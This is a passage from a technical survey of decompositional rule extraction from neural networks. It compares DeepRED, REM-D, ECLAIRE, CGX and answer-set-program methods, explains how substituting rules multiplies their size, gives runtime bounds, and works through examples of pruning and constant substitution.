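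Errors can accumulate from layer to layer in this procedure, as Zilke warns. For example, if a premise has three conditions on hidden neurons and the rules for each condition are wrong on 2% of inputs, the premise may be wrong on up to 6%. The downstream tree that produced the premise can add its own errors.

### How a tree becomes a set of rules

The simplest way to convert a decision tree into rules is to make one rule from each path from the root to a leaf. The tests on the path form the premise, and the leaf gives the answer. Every input follows exactly one path, so these rules never overlap or contradict each other. Joining the premises of the "yes" paths with OR gives a DNF formula for the condition, and doing the same with the "no" paths gives a formula for its negation.

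Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, derive limits on the number and length of these rules. A tree trained on N examples has at most N leaves, because in the worst case each example has its own leaf. The tree therefore gives at most N rules, each with at most N − 1 conditions in its premise.

C5.0, the successor to C4.5, can also simplify the rules after building the tree. The tutorial *C5.0* illustrates this with 2,772 thyroid cases, for which a tree with 14 leaves becomes seven rules and a default answer. The simplified rules can overlap. One assigns every case with a TSH level above 6 to the class "compensated", although 116 of the 270 training cases it covers belong to other classes. Another predicts "primary" when TSH is above 6 and a second measurement, FTI, is at most 65. When both apply, C5.0 weights each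 prediction by its rule's confidence and chooses "primary", which has a weight of 0.892 against 0.570 for "compensated". On 1,000 test cases, the rules were wrong on 0.5% and the tree on 0.4%.

These votes matter when an extractor inserts the rules into a larger formula. If it keeps only the rules for "yes", a weak rule that the "no" rules would have outvoted now determines the result alone. González and colleagues describe a similar problem with their own simplification of C4.5 rules, after which the formulas for h > 0.5 and h ≤ 0.5 may both be true or both be false for the same example.

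### Stopping a tree early

Every condition in a tree for a hidden layer requires another tree for the layer below, so small trees matter more here than in ordinary machine learning. DeepRED has two settings that stop a tree from growing. *Class dominance* stops it from splitting a group of examples once the share with the most common answer exceeds a threshold, which Zilke and colleagues varied between 92% and 99%. *Minimum data base size* stops it from splitting a group smaller than a set share of the training data, which they varied between 0% and 2%. In both cases, the group becomes a leaf labelled with its most common answer.

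These settings give up detail to keep the trees small. At 92% class dominance, a leaf can be wrong on almost 8% of the training examples that reach it. With 20,000 training examples and a minimum of 2%, a group of fewer than 400 becomes a leaf however mixed its classes are. Zilke and colleagues also limited trees to a depth of ten, so a premise had at most ten conditions and a tree had at most 1,024 leaves.

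Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues controlled tree size by setting the minimum number of examples C5.0 needs to split a group. They tested this on 1,000 random points with ten features between 0 and 1, labelled with the XOR of the first two features after rounding. With a minimum below 25, a version of DeepRED that uses C5.0 did not finish within the six-hour limit. On a dataset with 26 letters, they had to set the minimum to at least a quarter of the training set, which made the trees so crude that the rules agreed with the network on only about 4% of cases. They found that their own method, ECLAIRE, was also sensitive to this setting and the best value differed from task to task.

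### Keeping hidden neurons in the rules

DeepRED discards its rules about individual layers after combining them. Zilke suggested keeping this information, for example by using brackets in the final rules to show which neuron each part came from, but left that for future work because it would make the rules longer.

Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, also keep the hidden neurons and run C5.0 between adjacent layers in the same descending order, but they write the result as an answer set program, which is a type of logic program. A rule "A ← B, C" means that A holds if B and C both hold, and software called a solver works out everything that follows from the rules. The expression "not A" holds when the rules give no way to derive A.

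Each condition on a hidden neuron becomes a named statement in the program, and each rule refers only to the layer below. The solver applies the rules in order from inputs to output, so the extractor doesn't need to substitute one layer's rules into the next. When a tree uses both a condition and its opposite, the program defines one of them and writes the other with "not", so the extractor has one fewer tree to learn.

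Trieu and Son's small example is a network that computes the XOR of two binary inputs, x0 and x1. Its first hidden layer has four neurons, a0 to a3, and its second has two, b0 and b1. The neurons use tanh, an S-shaped activation function with values between −1 and 1. The recorded values, rounded to two decimals, are as follows.

| x0, x1 | a0 | a1 | a2 | a3 | b0 | b1 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
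| 0, 0 | −0.33 | 0.22 | −0.36 | −0.31 | −0.44 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | −0.93 | 0.75 | 0.44 | −0.89 | −0.23 | −0.63 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.42 | 0.70 | −0.84 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | −0.71 | 0.92 | −0.35 | −0.54 | −0.37 | 0.69 | 0 |

C5.0 first predicts the answer from b0 and b1. One split on b0 is enough, because b0 is at most −0.37 whenever the answer is 0 and above −0.37 whenever it is 1.

The next tree has to predict from a0 to a3 whether b0 ≤ −0.37, which is true for the inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1. C5.0 chooses a1, but a single cut in a1 doesn't work, since a1 has its lowest value for 0, 0 and its highest for 1, 1. The tree therefore needs two thresholds, and gives the conditions a1 ≤ 0.22 and a1 > 0.75. Two more trees describe these in terms of the inputs. In simplified notation, the whole program is:

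- class 0 ← b0 ≤ −0.37
- class 1 ← not (b0 ≤ −0.37)
- b0 ≤ −0.37 ← a1 ≤ 0.22
- b0 ≤ −0.37 ← a1 > 0.75
- a1 ≤ 0.22 ← x0 ≤ 0, x1 ≤ 0
- a1 > 0.75 ← x0 > 0, x1 > 0

For the input (1, 0), neither of the last two rules applies. The solver therefore cannot derive b0 ≤ −0.37, and the answer is class 1. The program is correct for all four inputs and uses only two of the six hidden neurons.

The same table supports a different description, with every threshold at zero. Only the input 1, 0 makes b0 positive, and only 0, 1 makes b1 negative, so the answer is 1 exactly when b0 > 0 or b1 ≤ 0. In the first hidden layer, a0 > 0 holds only for 1, 0, and a2 > 0 only for 0, 1. This description is also correct for all four inputs, but it uses b1, a0 and a2, which the program leaves out, and doesn't use a1. So a neuron missing from the rules may still carry information about the answer.

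### How well xDNN(ASP) performed

Trieu and Son tested their system on the same kind of XOR data that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used, and on a harder version in which the answer is the XOR of three rounded features. An ordinary decision tree trained on the data reached 84.4% accuracy on the two-feature task and 52.3% on the three-feature task. The table gives some of their results for networks of different sizes.

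| Task | Hidden neurons | Network accuracy | Program accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two features | 128 | 96.3% | 94.0% |
| XOR of two features | 32 | 95.1% | 92.6% |
| XOR of three features | 128 | 91.9% | 83.4% |
| XOR of three features | 32 | 90.3% | 80.7% |
| XOR of three features | 10 | 92.1% | 82.8% |

Trieu and Son compared the methods on five networks for the two-feature task, and the programs were more accurate than the rules from ECLAIRE, DeepRED and REM-D (a DeepRED variant) on all five. ECLAIRE's results also varied more. For one network design, its accuracy was 99.5% on one split of the data and about 65% on another. However, all five networks had only one hidden layer, so the comparison didn't test the step from one hidden layer to the next, where errors could accumulate.

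Trieu and Son define fidelity as the program's accuracy divided by the network's, not as the share of cases on which the two agree. For the first row of the table, this ratio is 97.6%. The network is wrong on 3.7% of cases and the program on 6%, so they agree on between 90.3% and 97.7% of cases, depending on how far their errors overlap. For the 128-neuron network on the three-feature task, the range of possible agreement is 75.3% to 91.5%.

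The algorithm also trains the rules for the final answer on the true labels, not on the network's output, which favours accuracy over fidelity.

Because the hidden neurons keep their names, Trieu and Son can count how often each one appears in the rules. They define a neuron's impact as the number of times it appears in rule heads multiplied by the number of times it appears in rule bodies. In the 128-neuron network for the three-feature task, a small group of neurons had most of the impact. They then trained a new network with only ten hidden neurons, which was about as accurate as the original. This shows that ten neurons are enough for the task, but not that the impact score had found the right ones, because the new network did not reuse neurons from the original.

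Trieu and Son report that the program's size grows in proportion to the network's, and they concede that a program for a large network may be hard to inspect by eye. They recommend using such programs for automated analysis, such as finding important features or explaining single answers.

### What true/false conditions lose

A condition such as h > 0.5 treats all values on the same side of the threshold alike. Suppose two hidden neurons have values u and v between 0 and 1, and a downstream neuron turns on when u + v ≥ 1. It is on when u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, and off when u = 0.6 and v = 0.3. In both cases u > 0.5 is true and v > 0.5 is false, so no rule that uses only these two conditions can predict both outcomes correctly.

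Adding thresholds helps, but tests on single neurons can only approximate the slanted boundary u + v = 1 with steps. Zilke gives the similar example of i1 ≥ i2 for two numerical inputs. A single neuron computes this exactly with weights of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0, while C4.5 may need a cut for every training example. In a hidden layer, each of these cuts would also require another tree in the layer below.

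*Bern2Edge* (2026) uses a network that learns the shape of its activation functions as Bernstein polynomials. It derives candidate rules from those shapes instead of using trees to find the cuts. Another option is to change the network so that one threshold per neuron is enough.

### Retraining the network before extraction

González and colleagues, from the Darmstadt group that developed DeepRED, tried two ways of retraining a network to simplify the rules extracted from it.

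The first method, *weight sparseness pruning*, tries removing connections one at a time, starting with those whose neighbours are mostly still in place, so that no neuron stays connected to most of an adjacent layer. It retrains the network after each removal and restores the connection if accuracy doesn't recover to within one percentage point of the original.

The second, *activation polarization*, pushes the hidden neurons towards −1 or 1, the two ends of the tanh range. It adds a penalty to the training loss for each hidden neuron, based on r, the average absolute value of that neuron over all examples:

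> 0.99 · log(0.99 / r) + 0.01 · log(0.01 / (1 − r))

With natural logarithms, this is 0.64 when r is 0.5, 0.07 when r is 0.9, and 0 when r reaches the target of 0.99. The method increases the penalty's weight step by step and goes back one step if accuracy falls.

The rules describe the altered network rather than the original, as with Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N method. For this reason, an earlier survey by Zilke excluded methods that retrain the network.

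The experiments used 20 Boolean functions of 6 to 14 variables. Nineteen were random combinations of AND, OR and NOT, and the other was the parity of eight inputs, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. For each function, González and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on every possible input until it made no errors. Before retraining, the network's answers were therefore all correct, so accuracy also measured fidelity. They then used an extended version of DeepRED to extract rules from the original networks, from pruned networks, and from networks polarized and then pruned. C4.5 could use any thresholds in some runs and only zero, the middle of the range, in others.

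Pruning made the rules between layers much more compact. One of the functions was

> (x1 ∧ x3 ∧ x5) ∨ (¬x0 ∧ x2 ∧ ¬x3 ∧ ¬x4 ∧ ¬x5)

The rules from the original network represent this function correctly but indirectly. They express x5 in the first conjunction through two hidden neurons, whose descriptions have 28 conditions in total. After polarization and pruning, each condition on the first hidden layer corresponds to a single input, such as x5, or a conjunction of two inputs, such as x1 ∧ x3.

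Even so, one threshold wasn't enough for every neuron in this network. The activation of one neuron in the second hidden layer is at most −0.99 when the first conjunction of the function holds, above 0.88 when the second holds, and between these values when neither holds. The output is 1 at both extremes, so the rules need two thresholds for that neuron.

The two kinds of retraining also worked against each other. Pruning alone removed a large share of the connections but spread the activations more evenly over their range. Polarizing first kept the activations near the ends, but then far fewer connections could be removed. When C4.5 could choose its own thresholds, retraining did not substantially change accuracy on the full data. When it could use only zero as a threshold, accuracy fell clearly for networks that were only pruned, but not for those that were also polarized. González and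 colleagues suggest this is because pruning concentrates the network's logic in fewer neurons, so each neuron needs more thresholds.

They also repeated the extraction with part of the data and tested the rules on the rest. For comparison, they trained C4.5 directly on the inputs and outputs.

| Network | Compared with C4.5 on 25% of the data |
|---|---|
| No retraining | no significant difference |
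| Pruned | better on 16 of 20 functions |
| Polarized and pruned | better on 14 of 19 |
| Polarized and pruned, thresholds at zero only | better on 16 of 19 |

With 10% and 50% of the data, both kinds of retrained network with freely chosen thresholds also did significantly better than C4.5 on one of the two statistical tests. The comparison with the original networks was less clear. Pruning alone gave significantly better rules than no retraining on both tests at only one data size, 25%.

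DeepRED recovered parity from a network that Zilke and colleagues built by hand, with only a few connections per neuron. When González and colleagues later trained fully connected networks of the same shape, most of the logic ended up between the inputs and the first hidden layer, and the trees there overfitted the data. They had developed the retraining partly to solve this problem, but accuracy on unseen inputs stayed at or below 50%, no better than guessing.

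## Substituting one layer's rules into the next

An extractor that trains trees for every layer produces a separate set of rules for each. Only the first hidden layer's rules test the network's inputs; the rest test hidden neurons, and a reader learns little about the case at hand from a condition such as h2 > 0.5. Substitution replaces each condition on a hidden neuron with the rules that describe it in terms of the layer below, until only conditions on the inputs remain.

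This step is the bottleneck in DeepRED. Zilke and colleagues ran DeepRED 141 times, and 65 runs did not finish. Of those, 54 exceeded the memory limit of 10,000 MB, mostly while merging the rules of different layers.

### DeepRED's merge

DeepRED starts with the rules for one output, which test the last hidden layer, and repeats three operations:

1. Replace each condition with its rules in the layer below, and multiply out the result.
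2. Delete every premise that no input can satisfy, such as i1 < 0.1 ∧ i1 > 0.2.
3. Delete redundant conditions. In i1 > 0.4 ∧ i1 > 0.5, for example, the first condition adds nothing.

Each round brings the rules one layer closer to the inputs, so a network with three hidden layers needs three rounds.

We have to multiply out because a premise requires all of its conditions, and each condition may have several rules that make it true. The merged set must therefore contain one premise for every way of choosing one rule per condition. In the CRED example from the previous section, the premise for class 1 is h2 > 0.5 ∧ h1 ≤ 0.6. The first condition has three rules and the second, in Zilke's version, has one, so there are three combinations.

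| Rule for h2 > 0.5 | Rule for h1 ≤ 0.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| i0 > 0.5 | i0 ≤ 0.4 | impossible, deleted |
| i0 ≤ 0.5 ∧ i1 = a | i0 ≤ 0.4 | i0 ≤ 0.4 ∧ i1 = a |
| i0 ≤ 0.5 ∧ i1 = b | i0 ≤ 0.4 | i0 ≤ 0.4 ∧ i1 = b |

In the last two rows, i0 ≤ 0.4 makes i0 ≤ 0.5 redundant.

None of the three operations changes which inputs satisfy the rules for a class. Multiplying out only rewrites (A ∨ B) ∧ C as (A ∧ C) ∨ (B ∧ C), a deleted premise was never true, and a deleted condition was already implied by another. Any error in the merged rules therefore comes from the trees.

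Deleting contradictory premises works less well between hidden layers than at the inputs. The merge can detect a contradiction between two conditions on the same neuron, but h2 > 0.5 and h1 ≤ 0.6 concern different neurons. If no input satisfied both, the merge could detect this only after expressing them in terms of the inputs. Until then, it would keep the impossible premise and multiply it like any other.

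### The growth in numbers

Suppose a network has only two hidden layers, and one class has ten rules with three conditions each. If each condition has four rules in the layer below, every premise turns into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 premises, and the ten rules become 640. If those lower-layer rules also have three conditions each, the new premises have nine. A second substitution, again with four three-condition rules per condition, gives 640·4⁹, or about 168 million premises with 27 conditions each, before any deletion. Storing them at four bytes per condition would take about 18 GB, well over the limit that Zilke and colleagues set.

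Substituting one layer's rules into the next produces x·zʸ rules, where x is the number of rules before substitution, y the number of conditions in each, and z the number of rules for each condition. Shams, Dimanov and colleagues use this formula in *REM* to analyse REM-D, a successor to DeepRED. The number of conditions matters most because it is the exponent, and each substitution increases it for the next one.

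It therefore helps to delete redundant conditions after every round instead of once at the end. If the 640 premises shrank from nine conditions each to six, the second substitution would give 640·4⁶, or about 2.6 million premises, 64 times fewer than with nine.

For some functions, however, there is nothing to delete. The parity of eight inputs is the XOR of two values, each of which is the XOR of two more, each of which is the XOR of two inputs. The formula for u XOR v is (u ∧ ¬v) ∨ (¬u ∧ v), which has two premises of two conditions. Substitution replaces each condition, negated or not, with two premises of two conditions. One substitution therefore gives 2·2² = 8 premises of four conditions, and a second gives 8·2⁴ = 128 premises of eight conditions. These premises contain no contradictions or redundant conditions, because u and v depend on different inputs.

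Zilke and colleagues point out that ordinary rules need all 128 premises to describe this function, and DeepRED's most accurate rules were exactly that size. When a function has no short DNF, every method that outputs an exact DNF will return a long one, so the growth isn't always a flaw in the merge.

### REM-D

REM-D, from 2021, makes two main changes to DeepRED. It uses C5.0 in place of C4.5, because C5.0 runs faster, needs less memory and tends to produce smaller rule sets. It also substitutes rules as soon as it has extracted them, whereas DeepRED first learns the rules for all layers, keeps them in memory, and merges them at the end.

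Early substitution reduces the number of trees trained as well as memory use. Suppose the condition g2 > 0.4 appears only in a premise that also contains g1 ≤ 0.3 and g1 > 0.7. REM-D deletes this premise before moving to the next layer, so it never trains a tree for g2 > 0.4. DeepRED would train that tree, and possibly more trees for the conditions in it, before detecting that the premise was impossible.

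Smaller trees reduce y and z, and early deletion can reduce x and y, but the number of premises is still x·zʸ, which grows exponentially with y. In the parity example, early deletion would save nothing. Shams and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case is exponential and can make extraction infeasible for large datasets. They expect C5.0's pruning to avoid this case in practice, and they suggest limiting tree depth or training the trees on part of the data.

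Their analysis also has a second exponential term, for the number of trees. With n training examples, a tree has at most n − 1 splits, and in the worst case each split is a new condition that needs its own tree. For k hidden layers, they calculate a total of 1 + (n − 1) + … + (n − 1)ᵏ trees per class, which is almost a billion for 1,000 examples and three hidden layers.

This second estimate is too pessimistic, because REM-D trains only one tree for each distinct condition. A cut separates two of a neuron's n recorded values, so each neuron has at most n(n − 1)/2 cuts, with two conditions for each. A layer of m neurons therefore has at most mn(n − 1) distinct conditions, wherever it is in the network. The number of trees can be large, but it grows only in proportion to the number of layers. The worst case is exponential because of multiplying out the substituted rules.

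Substitution can also change which class REM-D predicts when an input satisfies rules for more than one class, because REM-D chooses the class with the most satisfied rules. Suppose that class 1 requires condition h, which has two overlapping rules, and class 2 requires condition g, which has one. An input that satisfies all three rules makes both h and g true, so in the layered rules the classes tie with one satisfied rule each. After substitution, class 1 has two satisfied rules and wins. The merged premises for each class are still logically equivalent to the layered ones, but the count depends on how the premises are divided into rules.

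### ECLAIRE

ECLAIRE, the method of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, avoids multiplying out by never describing one hidden layer in terms of another. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty set of rules.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the class that the network predicts.
3. Take one hidden layer and record its values on every example.
4. Train C5.0 to predict the network's class directly from these values, and turn the result into rules.
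5. Take the premise of one of these rules. Label each training example "true" if its recorded values satisfy the whole premise, and "false" otherwise.
6. Train C5.0 again, this time to predict this label from the network's inputs.
7. For each new rule that answers "true", add its premise to the set from step 1, together with the class that the rule in step 5 predicted.
8. Repeat steps 5 to 7 for every rule of the layer, and steps 3 to 7 for every hidden layer.

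To classify a new case, ECLAIRE takes a majority vote of the rules that apply, and uses a default class if none do.

In the CRED example, DeepRED learns one tree for each condition in the premise h2 > 0.5 ∧ h1 ≤ 0.6 and combines their rules. ECLAIRE learns a single tree for the whole premise, labeling an example "true" only if both conditions hold. That tree could return i0 ≤ 0.4 ∧ i1 = a and i0 ≤ 0.4 ∧ i1 = b directly. It never produces the impossible combination of i0 > 0.5 and i0 ≤ 0.4, because no training example satisfies both.

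If two conditions in a premise have N1 and N2 rules, DeepRED and REM-D turn the premise into N1·N2 premises. In ECLAIRE, each premise has one set of rules, however many conditions it contains. If two premises have N1 and N2 rules, ECLAIRE adds N1 + N2 rules to its set.

For the network above with two hidden layers, ten rules per layer and four input rules per premise would give 2 × 10 × 4 = 80 rules, compared with 168 million. Four may be too few, since a whole premise can be harder to describe than a single condition, but even 100 input rules per premise would give 2,000 rules in total.

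Adding also makes the size of the result vary less. If each condition in the earlier calculation had five rules instead of four, the 168 million premises would become 2.4 billion, while ECLAIRE's 80 rules would become 100. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use this to explain why REM-D's rule sets vary so much in size. Decision trees are sensitive to their training data, and multiplying out amplifies the differences. On one dataset, REM-D's rule sets averaged 3,337 rules with a standard deviation of 6,281, while ECLAIRE's averaged 87 with a standard deviation of 16.

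Shams and colleagues had suggested instead that some trained networks are inherently easier to interpret than others. ECLAIRE's smaller variation fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out theirs. Networks could differ in how easily rules can link their hidden layers, and this wouldn't affect ECLAIRE because it never learns such rules.

### The runtime theorem

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prove that ECLAIRE's running time is polynomial. Let N be the number of training examples, d the number of hidden layers, and m the largest number of values in any layer, including the inputs. If the rule learner builds its rules from a decision tree of the usual kind and takes time proportional to at most Nᵖmᵠ, where p and q are fixed whole numbers, then ECLAIRE's running time grows as

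> O(d · N^max(3, p+1) · m^q)

For C5.0, which takes time proportional to N²m in the worst case, this is O(dN³m).

The proof counts the work for one hidden layer. The first run of C5.0 takes time N²m and gives at most N rules. For each of these rules, ECLAIRE does three things:

- It checks a premise of at most N − 1 conditions on N examples, which takes time proportional to N².
- It runs C5.0 on the inputs, which takes N²m.
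- It adds up to N new rules of up to N − 1 conditions each, which takes N².

The largest of these is N²m. Repeating this for N rules in each of d layers gives dN³m. Each layer has at most N premises, and each premise gives at most N rules, so the final set has at most dN² rules.

Doubling the number of layers doubles this bound, but doubling the training data multiplies it by eight. ECLAIRE extracts each layer's rules independently, so it can process the layers in parallel on different processors. DeepRED and REM-D must process the layers in sequence because the rules from one layer determine which conditions to describe in the next.

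The theorem doesn't conflict with Wurm's proof that checking a rule against every possible input is co-NP-complete, because ECLAIRE fits its rules to the training examples without checking them on all inputs. The theorem limits how long extraction takes but doesn't guarantee fidelity.

According to *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), methods such as ECLAIRE and DeepRED typically scale only to very small networks because their search space grows exponentially with the number of attributes. The theorem shows otherwise for ECLAIRE's running time with C5.0, since the bound is only proportional to m. But the largest network in ECLAIRE's experiments was small by current standards, having five hidden layers with 248 neurons in total.

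### What ECLAIRE gives up

Each of ECLAIRE's final rules approximates a premise in a single hidden layer, and the set mixes rules from all layers, so it does not show how one layer feeds the next. Recording which layer each rule came from would still not show how that layer computes its values from the one below. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare the method to a random forest, in which many trees vote. The hidden layers serve as different views of the same data, from which C5.0 can learn different rules.

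These views overlap considerably. In the network with five hidden layers, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that using only every third layer halved both the running time and the number of rules, with very little loss of fidelity. ECLAIRE's rules can therefore match the network's predictions closely even when most of the layers are left out of the extraction.

Skipping the intermediate layers can also make the learning problem harder. Zilke and colleagues point out that DeepRED may need only four of the 16 possible inputs (0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110) to recover the parity of four bits. If the intermediate values are u = x1 XOR x2 and v = x3 XOR x4, these four inputs include every combination of x1 and x2, of x3 and x4, and of u and v, so the training data for each tree covers every case of the small function it has to learn.

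ECLAIRE would have to learn a premise such as u ∧ ¬v from all four inputs at once. Of these four examples, only 1000 satisfies it. The tree could return x1 ∧ ¬x2, which fits all four examples but differs from u ∧ ¬v on four of the 16 possible inputs. More training data may remove this problem, but DeepRED doesn't need it because it follows the network's structure.

A similar difficulty arises when there are many classes, because each premise in a hidden layer then tends to cover fewer examples, leaving the second tree few "true" examples to learn from. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues think this is why ECLAIRE did worse than C5.0 used purely pedagogically on the dataset whose classes are the 26 letters.

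Errors can accumulate over fewer steps in ECLAIRE than in DeepRED. In a network with five hidden layers, DeepRED goes from the output to the inputs through six sets of trees. ECLAIRE always uses two sets, one from a hidden layer to the output and one from the inputs to a premise.

In *CGXplain*, Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023) also criticise layer-by-layer substitution for passing errors down the network. Their method, CGX, starts with pedagogical rules and uses the hidden layers only to correct them. For each hidden layer, it learns rules that predict where the current rules disagree with the network. It then searches for the combinations of input conditions that best match each of these hidden-layer rules, and adds them only if fidelity improves.

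Hemker and colleagues report rule sets with over 80% fewer conditions than ECLAIRE's. They also replaced C5.0 with a linear programming method that penalises long rules, so the change in substitution is not the only possible reason for the reduction. On the XOR dataset, CGX added no rules from the hidden layers, so its output there was purely pedagogical, although the method is classed as decompositional.

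### Flat rules or shared expressions

An extractor can also avoid the growth by keeping each layer's rules separate, as in the answer set programs of Trieu and Son. Rules in later layers then refer to each condition by name, which gives a graph of shared expressions instead of a flat DNF.

In the earlier calculation, the ten output rules contain at most 30 different conditions. Each condition takes four rules to describe, which gives at most 120 rules containing at most 360 different conditions on the first hidden layer. Describing those conditions takes at most 1,440 rules over the inputs. The whole description therefore has at most 1,570 rules of three conditions each, and is logically equivalent to the 168 million premises.

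Multiplying out brackets makes a flat description longer, and so does copying an expression each time a later expression uses it. A nested formula avoids multiplying out but still copies expressions, while a shared description avoids both. Parity shows the two effects separately. The table gives the number of conditions needed for parity when the network combines its inputs in pairs.

| Inputs | Flat DNF | Nested formula | Shared expressions |
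|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 12 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 64 | 28 |
| 16 | 524,288 | 256 | 60 |

The last column counts four conditions for each XOR of two values, and there is always one XOR fewer than there are inputs.

Nunn, Sälzer and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Logic for Reasoning about Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks* that sharing expressions keeps the description small for a class of graph neural networks. These networks compute each node's values from its own values and the sum of its neighbours' values. Their weights are whole numbers, and their activation function limits every value to between 0 and 1, so all values are exactly 0 or 1. An algorithm can build an exactly equivalent formula for such a network in polynomial time. At each layer, it refers to the expressions it has already built instead of writing them out again.

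This works partly because of sharing and partly because Nunn and colleagues leave each neuron as a weighted inequality, which their logic allows. If an extractor writes neurons in DNF instead, the rule for a single neuron can be long. For example, "at least 5 of 9" takes 126 premises before any substitution.

Software that needs an ordinary formula can still avoid copying shared expressions by introducing a new variable for each one and adding a statement that the variable is true exactly when the expression is. The Tseitin transformation is based on this idea, and Nunn and colleagues use a similar construction. The new formula is satisfiable exactly when the original is, so a program can use it to check properties of the network.

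The shared form is harder for a person to follow. To check why one input got its answer, a reader of the flat rules needs a single premise, which has 27 conditions in the earlier calculation. In the shared form, the same explanation uses one output rule, three rules below it and nine below those, which makes 13 rules with 39 conditions. The 12 additional conditions are few, but they concern hidden neurons, and the reader has to remember what each one stands for because names such as h2 > 0.5 don't describe it.

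The shared form can also hide contradictions. In the CRED example, it lists three ways to make h2 > 0.5 true but does not show that one of them can never occur together with h1 ≤ 0.6. Merging the rules reveals this.

Flat rules are also easier to compare. *An Empirical Investigation Into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning* describes networks that learn layers of logical rules directly from data. The researchers converted three of these networks, and the function that had generated one dataset, to DNF and matched the rules line by line. The original function had 16 rules, and the networks had between eight and ten. One of the deep networks had learned five of the original rules exactly, which would have been hard to see in its layered form. However, the networks with several layers had performed better overall than those with one.

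## Pruning unused neurons and substituting constants

Deleting a condition before substitution removes much more than one condition from the final expression. In the earlier calculation, a premise with three conditions, each with four rules in the layer below, became 64 premises. If one of the three conditions is always true, the extractor can delete it and get 16 premises. If one is always false, the whole premise disappears. El Mekkaoui and colleagues find that the literature often gives too little attention to pruning extracted rules.

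An extractor can do much of this pruning in two passes. The backward pass starts at the output and deletes neurons that do not appear in any retained expression. The forward pass starts at the inputs, substitutes constants for neurons whose values never change, and deletes combinations of values that the layer below cannot produce. Neither pass changes the network's output on any input.

### The backward pass

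This pass needs a decision list or formula for every neuron.

```
needed = {output neuron}
for each layer, from the output to the first hidden layer:
    for each neuron in the layer:
        if the neuron is in needed:
            add every hidden neuron its expression mentions to needed
        else:
            delete the neuron and its expression
```

The extractor can replace an unused neuron's expression with 0 or 1, whichever is more convenient, instead of deleting the neuron. This doesn't change the output because no expression used to compute the output refers to that neuron.

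The extractor can safely delete all unused neurons at once. This would not be safe if it found removable neurons by switching them off one at a time and checking whether the output changed. In the tomato network, the output is n1 ∨ n2 and the two neurons always agree. Replacing either one with 0 changes no answer, but replacing both makes the answer "not ripe" for every tomato.

The pass can also keep neurons that have no effect, because an expression may mention a neuron without depending on it. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) gives the example (person ∧ nose) ∨ (¬person ∧ nose), which is equivalent to "nose". If these were two hidden neurons, the pass would keep "person" and all the lower neurons its expression mentions. The extractor should therefore simplify each expression first. The paper suggests the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method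 for shortening logical formulas.

### The forward pass

An input *reaches* an entry in a decision list if it fails all the earlier tests. The forward pass checks which inputs reach each entry and whether they pass its test.

```
for each layer, from the first hidden layer to the output:
    for each neuron left in the layer:
        for each entry in its decision list, from first to last:
            if no input both reaches the entry and passes its test:
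                delete the entry
            else if every input that reaches the entry passes its test:
                make its answer the default
                delete this entry and all later ones
                stop going through the list
        while the last entry has the same answer as the default:
            delete that entry
        if only the default is left:
            mark the neuron as constant
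```

A test on a constant neuron always holds or always fails, so the two cases in the inner loop also handle constant substitution. Liu and colleagues list four rules for making the same substitutions in a formula: 1 ∨ g is 1, 1 ∧ g is g, 0 ∧ g is 0, and 0 ∨ g is g.

The first case also removes entries that depend on impossible combinations of neuron values. Suppose an entry tests h4, and inputs reach it only when h2 is 1. If the layer below never makes h2 and h4 both 1, the entry never decides anything, even though each neuron is sometimes 1.

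These deletions don't change the neuron's value on any input, because each deleted entry either never determined that value or gave the same value that the default now gives.

### A worked network

The network in this example has four binary inputs, two hidden layers and one output, y. In the table, "x1 → 1" means "if x1, answer 1", and "else" marks the default.

| Neuron | Outputs 1 when | Decision list | Formula |
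|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2 | x1 → 1, ¬x2 → 0, x3 → 1, else 0 | x1 ∨ (x2 ∧ x3) |
| h2 | x3 + x4 ≥ 2 | ¬x3 → 0, x4 → 1, else 0 | x3 ∧ x4 |
| h3 | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | else 1 | 1 |
| h4 | x2 − x4 ≥ 1 | ¬x2 → 0, ¬x4 → 1, else 0 | x2 ∧ ¬x4 |
| g1 | 2h1 + h2 + h3 ≥ 2 | h1 → 1, ¬h2 → 0, h3 → 1, else 0 | h1 ∨ (h2 ∧ h3) |
| g2 | h2 + h4 ≥ 2 | ¬h2 → 0, h4 → 1, else 0 | h2 ∧ h4 |
| g3 | h4 ≥ 1 | h4 → 1, else 0 | h4 |
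| y | 2g1 + 2g2 + g3 ≥ 2 | g1 → 1, g2 → 1, else 0 | g1 ∨ g2 |

All eight neurons are 1-decision lists or constants, so ExtractNC can produce these descriptions from the weights. Substituting them into one another without pruning gives

> x1 ∨ (x2 ∧ x3) ∨ (x3 ∧ x4) ∨ (x3 ∧ x4 ∧ x2 ∧ ¬x4)

which has nine conditions.

The first backward pass deletes g3 because its weight of 1 in the output never changes the result. If g1 or g2 is 1, the sum reaches 2 without g3, and if both are 0, g3 cannot reach 2 alone. The pass keeps h4 for now because g2's rule includes it.

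The forward pass then finds that h3 is always 1. In the list for g1, every input that reaches the test on h3 passes it, so that test's output, 1, becomes the default. The list is now "h1 → 1, ¬h2 → 0, else 1", which is equivalent to h1 ∨ h2.

In g2's list, an input reaches the test on h4 only if h2 is 1, which requires x4 = 1. But h4 is 1 only if x4 = 0, so no input passes the test, and the extractor deletes that entry. The one remaining entry and the default both give 0, so g2 is always 0. The extractor then removes g2 from the output's list, leaving "g1 → 1, else 0".

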